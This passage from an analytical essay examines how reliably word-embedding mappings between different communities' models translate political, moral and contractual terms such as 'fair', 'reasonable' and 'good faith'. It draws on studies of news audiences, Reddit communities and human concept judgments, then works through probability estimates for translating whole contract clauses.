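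In these studies, a domain's internal structure affects alignment more than concreteness does. Numbers are abstract, yet they align better than almost anything else. Lewis and colleagues also found that grouping words by meaning separated good from poor agreement more clearly than concreteness did. Some words used in contracts may align better because of such structure. "Lessor" and "lessee" have a fixed relation to each other, as "mother" and "daughter" do, and so do "day", "month" and "year" in a payment schedule. "Reasonable" belongs to no such system, so it is more likely to have different neighbours in two models.

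None of these studies compares abstract and concrete words matched for frequency and number of senses in two English models trained on different communities' texts. Such a test would need terms from the same field, such as "warehouse" and "good faith" from commercial contracts, so that rotation errors that vary across the embedding space affect both kinds of word equally. It should measure the distance between each term's two vectors as well as P@1.

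## Moral, political and legal terms

Agreements often depend on words such as "harm", "fair" and "good faith", and mapping accuracy averaged over thousands of everyday words is a poor guide to how well those few map. None of the mapping studies discussed so far scored a list of legal or contractual terms. The closest evidence comes from political vocabulary, where several teams trained separate models on text from groups of English speakers with opposing views. In other experiments, people decided whether a word such as "justice" fits a particular case.

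### Audiences of opposed news channels

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues collected 86.6 million comments by 6.5 million people on the YouTube videos of four US news networks. They trained a separate fastText model for each network on the same amount of text. They fitted the rotations using only stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of", because these should be politically neutral. They then looked up the nearest neighbour of each of the 5,000 most frequent other words among 10,000 candidates in another network's space.

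The table gives the percentage of words that mapped to themselves in 2020. For the last column, every corpus was cut to the size of the smallest, which came from the conservative channel One America News (OANN).

| Direction | Three networks | All four networks, cut to OANN's size |
|---|---|---|
| CNN to MSNBC | 94.2 | 62.0 |
| CNN to Fox News | 90.2 | 61.1 |
| MSNBC to Fox News | 88.5 | 52.8 |
| Fox News to OANN | – | 52.7 |
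| CNN to OANN | – | 42.2 |

About 490 of the 5,000 words tested failed to map to themselves when translated from CNN to Fox News. But about 290 failed from CNN to MSNBC, whose audiences are politically closer. The wider political gap between CNN and Fox News therefore accounts for perhaps 200 of the 490 failures, or 4% of the words tested.

Cutting the amount of text had a much larger effect. It lowered the CNN-to-MSNBC score by 32 points and almost erased the difference between MSNBC and Fox News as targets. When noise makes about 1,900 words fail, 200 politically divisive ones are hard to pick out. An organisation with few documents would have the same difficulty.

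Even the 4% is uncertain, because many people comment on more than one channel. When KhudaBukhsh and colleagues assigned each person to the channel they commented on most, 84.3% of words mapped to themselves from CNN to Fox News and 82.0% from CNN to MSNBC, so CNN looked slightly closer to Fox News than to MSNBC. The researchers suggest that this filter splits liberal commenters between the two liberal channels. If so, the original 94.2% was probably high partly because the same people wrote on both.

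The researchers checked 100 random mismatches by hand and found 23 near-synonyms and three misspellings. They also describe mismatches involving insults, names of politicians and presenters, and ideological terms. "Socialism" in CNN-English translated to "capitalism" in Fox-English, "bigotry" to "paranoia" and "protests" to "riots". When they mapped three-word phrases, "black lives matter" translated to "all lives matter". All these terms are frequent, so rarity can't be the main cause. But these are examples, and the researchers don't report the failure rate for value-laden words as a group.

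The mismatch between "protests" and "riots" is more relevant to agreements than the one between "Cooper" and "Hannity". The CNN presenter "Cooper" translated to the Fox presenter "Hannity" because each audience praises its own presenter, and nobody confuses the two men. But commenters may apply "protests" and "riots" to the same events, just as parties to a contract may disagree about whether an event counts as "harm".

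Karjus and Cuskley (2023), in *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media*, compared about 1.5 million tweets by 11,000 US users who followed either only left-leaning or only right-leaning news outlets. The two sides differed most in what they talked about and to some extent in what their words meant. Karjus and Cuskley conclude that American English remains largely intelligible across the divide. They also describe terms with an extra meaning for some listeners, such as "inner city", which can refer to the area near a city's centre or hint at its racial make-up. A mapping could match such a term correctly even if only one side uses it as a hint.

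### Communities and individuals on Reddit

The YouTube test covered only frequent words. In *Aligning Multidimensional Worldviews and Discovering Ideological Differences*, Milbauer, Mathew and Evans (2021) used vocabularies of up to 30,000 words from 32 large Reddit communities. They trained a skip-gram model for each community and year, on over a billion comments in total. With the 5,000 most frequent words as anchors, their preferred linear mapping into a common reference space matched 70% of words to themselves in 2016 and 65% in 2019. In 2016, the right word was among the five nearest for 84% of words, including nearly half of those the mapping failed to match.

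A rotation fitted directly between pairs of communities matched only 52% of words in 2016. Fitting directly is closer to what two parties would do with their own models, but the result isn't fully comparable with the shared-reference figure, which involves only one community's vectors and the reference.

Milbauer and colleagues interpret the decline after 2016 as a sign that the communities' meanings were drifting apart, since the total amount of text had grown. That is possible, but the scores are averages that weight every community equally, and some communities may not have had more text even though the total grew.

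They expect the failing words to be either rare or polarised, but don't measure how many are of each kind. Some of their examples are clearly political. "Leftwing" in a mostly liberal forum translated to "rightwing" in a pro-Trump one, and "prolife" in the pro-Trump forum translated to "prochoice" in the liberal one. Political communities also had many mismatches among words about economics, even though they discussed similar topics.

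A mismatch can also occur without any disagreement. "Husband" translated to "wife" and "brother" to "sister" in a mapping from a forum on women's issues to one on men's. The women write about husbands in the contexts where the men write about wives. Business documents could have the same problem. A manufacturer may write about "customers" much as its client writes about "suppliers", so a mapping between their emails could swap the two parties to a contract.

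A mapping can also pair a word with a counterpart when the other community doesn't use that word. Players of the video game League of Legends write about "riot", the company that makes it, and the mapping paired this with "valve", the maker of a rival game. A mapping between the documents of two legal systems could likewise pair terms that play the same role, even if different rules apply to them.

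In *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models*, Johns (2024) built a separate model from word counts for each of 500 Reddit users, who had each written between 3.8 and 32.3 million words. Word meanings differed significantly between users. Concreteness, the variety of contexts in which a word occurs and social aspects of language use partly explained the differences. According to *Centroid analysis*, Johns also found differences in meaning between the same person's comments on different topics.

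Some of the variation between individuals may be noise. A word that a person uses once per million words occurs about four times in the smallest of these corpora and 32 times in the largest. Four occurrences gave a 39% chance of losing to a single competitor in the earlier toy model. In line with this, Johns (2023) reports that word similarities pooled over many users fit better than those of the best individual user. A model of an organisation's documents is therefore probably more reliable than a model of one employee's. But it is an average, and the person who signs or interprets a contract may use the disputed term differently.

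### How many meanings people attach to one word

Researchers can study meaning by asking people to apply a word to cases instead of inferring its meaning from text. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, did this with ten political words, including "justice", "fairness", "equality" and "honesty", and ten common words, such as "day", "friend" and "ceiling". One group judged the political words and another judged the common ones. The first group decided, for example, whether killing a murderer is justice or injustice, and whether it is fair to pay none of your workers because you can't afford to pay them all. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

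The researchers asked about each situation twice in slightly different words. After they excluded careless participants, the two answers agreed 86% of the time, so most people weren't guessing. They then grouped people with similar answers and estimated how many such groups, or distinct concepts, exist in the whole population. The estimate was about five for every word, political or not.

That number depends partly on the method. The sorting starts from a rule that favours few groups. Before it takes any answers into account, the first person forms a group, and the $n$th person starts a new one with probability $1/n$. Among $N$ people the rule therefore expects

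$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

groups. For the roughly 46 people who judged each word, this comes to 4.4, which is already close to five. When the researchers used a rule without this preference, the estimates rose by about two. It is fairly safe to conclude that people attach more than one concept to "justice", but less safe to conclude that the number is the same for "justice" and "day".

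The situations were also deliberate edge cases, such as dusk for "day" and "night". The experiment therefore gives a rough maximum for disagreement and can't show how often people disagree about "fairness" in ordinary use. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that people disagree more about moral and political words than about common ones.

A larger experiment did find more disagreement in a political domain. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Half were asked about animals and half about US politicians. The same sorting method, with about 90 people per word, found 5 to 13 concepts for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The starting rule alone would produce about five, so the politicians' figures clearly come from the answers. The chance that two random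 people shared a concept was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

Participants greatly overestimated how many others agreed with them. For most questions, they expected about two thirds of people to give the same answer, regardless of how many did. Most believed they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer. If people make the same mistake about the word "reasonable", two parties may sign a contract without asking each other what the word covers.

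Politicians' names aren't moral or legal terms, and people's opinions of a politician may influence which other politicians they find similar to that one. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about "fairness".

Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *Shades of confusion*, found that people can judge quite well which associations others share. They had 485 people choose the best-fitting colour for words from a set of 200. "Obligation" and "responsibility" were among the ten words with the most varied answers, while nearly everyone chose yellow for "lemon". Participants also rated how strongly they expected others to share their choice, and these ratings correlated with actual agreement at 0.88.

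This doesn't necessarily contradict Marti and colleagues. A correlation shows that people expect more agreement on "lemon" than on "obligation", but it would be just as high if they overestimated agreement on both. Colours are also an imprecise guide to meaning. "Noun" was another of the ten most varied words, although people probably agree fairly well on what a noun is.

Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, found that some people judge similarity mainly by category and would pair a train with a motorcycle, while others judge more by setting and would pair it with a platform. Two people with different tendencies succeeded less often in a guessing task that required them to communicate. The similarity tests used words for everyday animals and objects, so differences in meaning can cause misunderstandings even with concrete vocabulary.

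### Whether agreement terms are the weakest

No result so far compares lawyers' use of a moral term with other people's. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, lists this as a question for future research, namely whether judges understand "justice", "fairness" or "punishment" differently from the public. The proposed method is to collect short written responses to each word and embed them all with one text encoder. The distance between the responses of persons $i$ and $j$ is

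$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{1 - v_i^\top v_j}{2}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are vectors of length one. One then compares the average distance between a judge and a member of the public with the average distance between two members of the public. If the averages were 0.31 and 0.30, for example, judges would hardly stand apart. Because all responses go through the same encoder, there is no mapping error, although the encoder's own idea of similarity affects every distance.

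Until someone runs such tests, we have to predict how legal terms behave from the evidence on other words. The prediction depends on the kind of term.

| Kind of term | Examples | Expected match between two organisations' models | What a correct match can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a special legal sense | "execute", "relief" | Good if both models learned from contracts, poor if only one did | A different mix of senses |
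| Word that is rare in general text | "subrogation", "novation" | Poor unless both corpora contain many varied uses | Different practice behind the same standard clause |
| Term that the contract defines | "Affiliate", "Business Day" | Good | Different definitions |
| Common term that the contract leaves open | "reasonable", "fair" | Good if the corpora are large enough | Different decisions about particular cases |

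In a contract, to "execute" a document usually means to sign it. A model trained on news would place "execute" near words about killing, so the legal sense mainly causes errors when the two corpora come from different domains. When both corpora are contracts, the legal sense dominates in both.

"Subrogation" is an insurer's right to recover what it paid for a loss from whoever caused the loss. The word is rare in news but common in insurance policies, so a model trained on policies could place it well. However, policies often copy standard clauses, so many occurrences of the word add little information. If two insurers use the same clause, models trained on their policies will probably match the term correctly, even if the insurers exercise the right in different situations.

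Defined terms could match well for similar reasons. Suppose one company's contracts define an "Affiliate" as a business in which it owns more than 50%, while another company sets the threshold at 20%. A 30% stake would make a business an affiliate only under the second definition. The sentences surrounding the term may still be almost identical in both sets of contracts, in which case the two vectors would be too.

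The words people worry about most, such as "reasonable", are frequent in both general and legal text, so sampling noise should be small in a large corpus. Close competitors such as "fair" and "appropriate" could still cause wrong matches, but many of these errors would be harmless because the words are near-synonyms. Two companies might write "reasonable efforts" in thousands of similar sentences and still disagree about whether a two-week delay is reasonable. An embedding trained on their contracts can't reveal that disagreement unless the text also discusses such cases. Court opinions discuss them, so a model trained on opinions is more likely to reveal it.

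Courts sometimes settle such disagreements by appealing to a word's ordinary meaning. Marti and colleagues cite the US Supreme Court's ruling that a tomato is a vegetable for tax purposes because people ordinarily call it one. But their experiments suggest that a common word can have several ordinary meanings.

The phrase "good faith" is rarer than either "good" or "faith", so its vector is noisier than theirs. Milbauer and colleagues joined common two-word phrases into single units before training, which gave "socialized medicine" its own vector. Without this step, "good faith" would have no vector, and the average of the vectors for "good" and "faith" would probably lie closer to religion than to honest dealing.

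The claim that agreement terms are the weakest part of a mapping is therefore plausible for rare terms and phrases in small corpora, and for special senses when the domains differ. It is doubtful for "fair" and "reasonable", which may map well and still cause disputes, because people can use a word in similar sentences but apply it to different cases.

### A clause with five terms

One misunderstood term can make an agreement fail, so accuracy for a whole clause matters more than average accuracy per term. An invented example is "A supplier that causes harm through a material breach shall pay fair compensation within a reasonable time, and both parties shall act in good faith." Its five critical terms are "harm", "material breach", "fair", "reasonable" and "good faith".

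If the mapping gets each term right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability $p^5$.

| Accuracy per term | All five right | At least four right | Possible range for all five without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 99.9% | 95–99% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 74% | 0–80% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3% | 0–30% |

Even an accuracy of 0.8 per term, which would be a very good score between two languages, gives the five-term clause only a one-in-three chance of being translated correctly. If the terms differ in accuracy, the least accurate one lowers that chance the most. With two terms at 0.99, two at 0.8 and one at 0.3, the chance is 19%. Raising the worst term to 0.8 would increase it to 50%.

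As a rough comparison with real data, the 90.2% accuracy that KhudaBukhsh and colleagues measured from CNN to Fox News would give a 60% chance of translating all five terms correctly. The 61.1% from the smaller corpora would give 9%. The measured accuracies are averages over frequent words, so these results only illustrate the calculation. The accuracies also count harmless near-synonyms and misspellings as errors. If these make up 26% of the mismatches, as in the sample of 100, the 60% rises to 69%.

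Independence is unlikely to hold, because several terms can fail for the same reason. If the rotation fits legal vocabulary badly, it may misplace all five terms at once. Suppose that half of all mappings get every term right and the other half get each term right with probability 0.6. The average accuracy is still 0.8, but the chance that all five are right rises from 33% to

$$\frac{1 + 0.6^5}{2} \approx 54\%$$

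The chance that at least four are wrong also rises, from 0.7% to 4.4%, so shared causes make both error-free clauses and clauses with many errors more common.

Errors can also be linked in the opposite way. If two models disagree about the distance between "fair" and "reasonable", a better position for one may mean a worse position for the other, which makes the chance of getting the whole clause right lower than under independence. The last column of the table gives the limits on that chance for any kind of dependence. When each term has a 0.99 chance of being right, the clause is likely to be right however the errors are related, but at 0.8 its chance depends almost entirely on how they are related.

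The calculation also assumes that the mapping handles each term separately. Text encoders embed whole clauses, so the other words can identify the right clause even if the encoders differ on "fair". Human readers can likewise work out an unfamiliar term from its context, so a mapping error doesn't always lead to a misunderstanding.

### Definitions, examples and agreed anchors

Replacing a difficult term with a definition helps if the words in the definition are easier to match. If a definition of "material breach" depends on three words, each matched with 99% accuracy, it has a 97% chance of being translated correctly. With eight words at 90% each, the chance is only 43%, which may be worse than for the original term. Defining it as "a failure that substantially deprives the other party of its benefits" still leaves "substantially" open to interpretation. "A payment more than 30 days late"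 is much easier to apply, although it covers fewer kinds of breach.

Even words that look clear may need a definition, and contract drafters who define "material breach" might not think to define "smoking". Duan and Lupyan describe earlier research on a US survey question that asked whether people had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. About half of the respondents counted only puffs they had inhaled. Some 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished, while 54% counted a cigarette after a single puff. Across 37 everyday survey concepts, only 51% of respondents shared the most common interpretation.

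In the earlier translation experiment, the models adopted false definitions more often for rare nouns than for frequent ones, so language models may follow a definition of "subrogation" more reliably than an unusual definition of "fair". The false definitions contradicted the nouns' real meanings, so a definition that only narrows a word's usual meaning may be easier to follow.

A contract's definition of a term doesn't by itself help a mapping between word embeddings, because each word's vector comes from the training corpus, not the contract. To include the definition, one would have to embed its text with a text encoder or replace the term with its definition before comparing clauses.

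Examples are better suited to terms that the parties want to leave open. Each party could independently decide which situations on a list count as "harm", as participants did for "justice", and then discuss the differences. A short list can miss a disagreement. If the parties would classify 10% of situations differently, they will agree on all of ten random situations 35% of the time, and on all of thirty 4% of the time. Choosing edge cases instead should reveal differences sooner.

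Murthy and colleagues tested whether practice with feedback makes people's colour associations for words more similar. In 107 pairs, one person saw a target word and sent a colour, and the other guessed the word from a list of four. Both then learned whether the guess was right. Pairs at first did worse on words with varied colour associations than on words with consistent ones, but they improved on both over six rounds. Afterwards, their associations had become more similar for the practised words, compared with words they hadn't practised. This suggests that agreeing on examples of "harm" won't settle what "fair" means. Feedback in the game was also immediate, whereas parties to a contract may learn of a misunderstanding only when a dispute begins.

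Anchor pairs with agreed meanings help to fit the mapping, provided that the disputed terms aren't among them. When Milbauer and colleagues used all shared words as anchors in their 2016 data, 73% of words matched themselves, compared with 70% for 5,000 anchors and 62% for 1,000. They still chose 5,000 because they wanted to find differences between communities, and a mapping fitted on every word might hide those differences. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues used stopwords as anchors, which avoids this problem but provides little information about the region where legal terms lie.

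The parties to a contract could combine the two approaches by choosing as anchors many ordinary words and undisputed terms from their own field, such as "invoice", "delivery" and "warehouse". With text encoders, they could also use whole clauses whose application they have already agreed on. They should then check the mapping on other undisputed terms before they interpret the distance between their two vectors for "fair".
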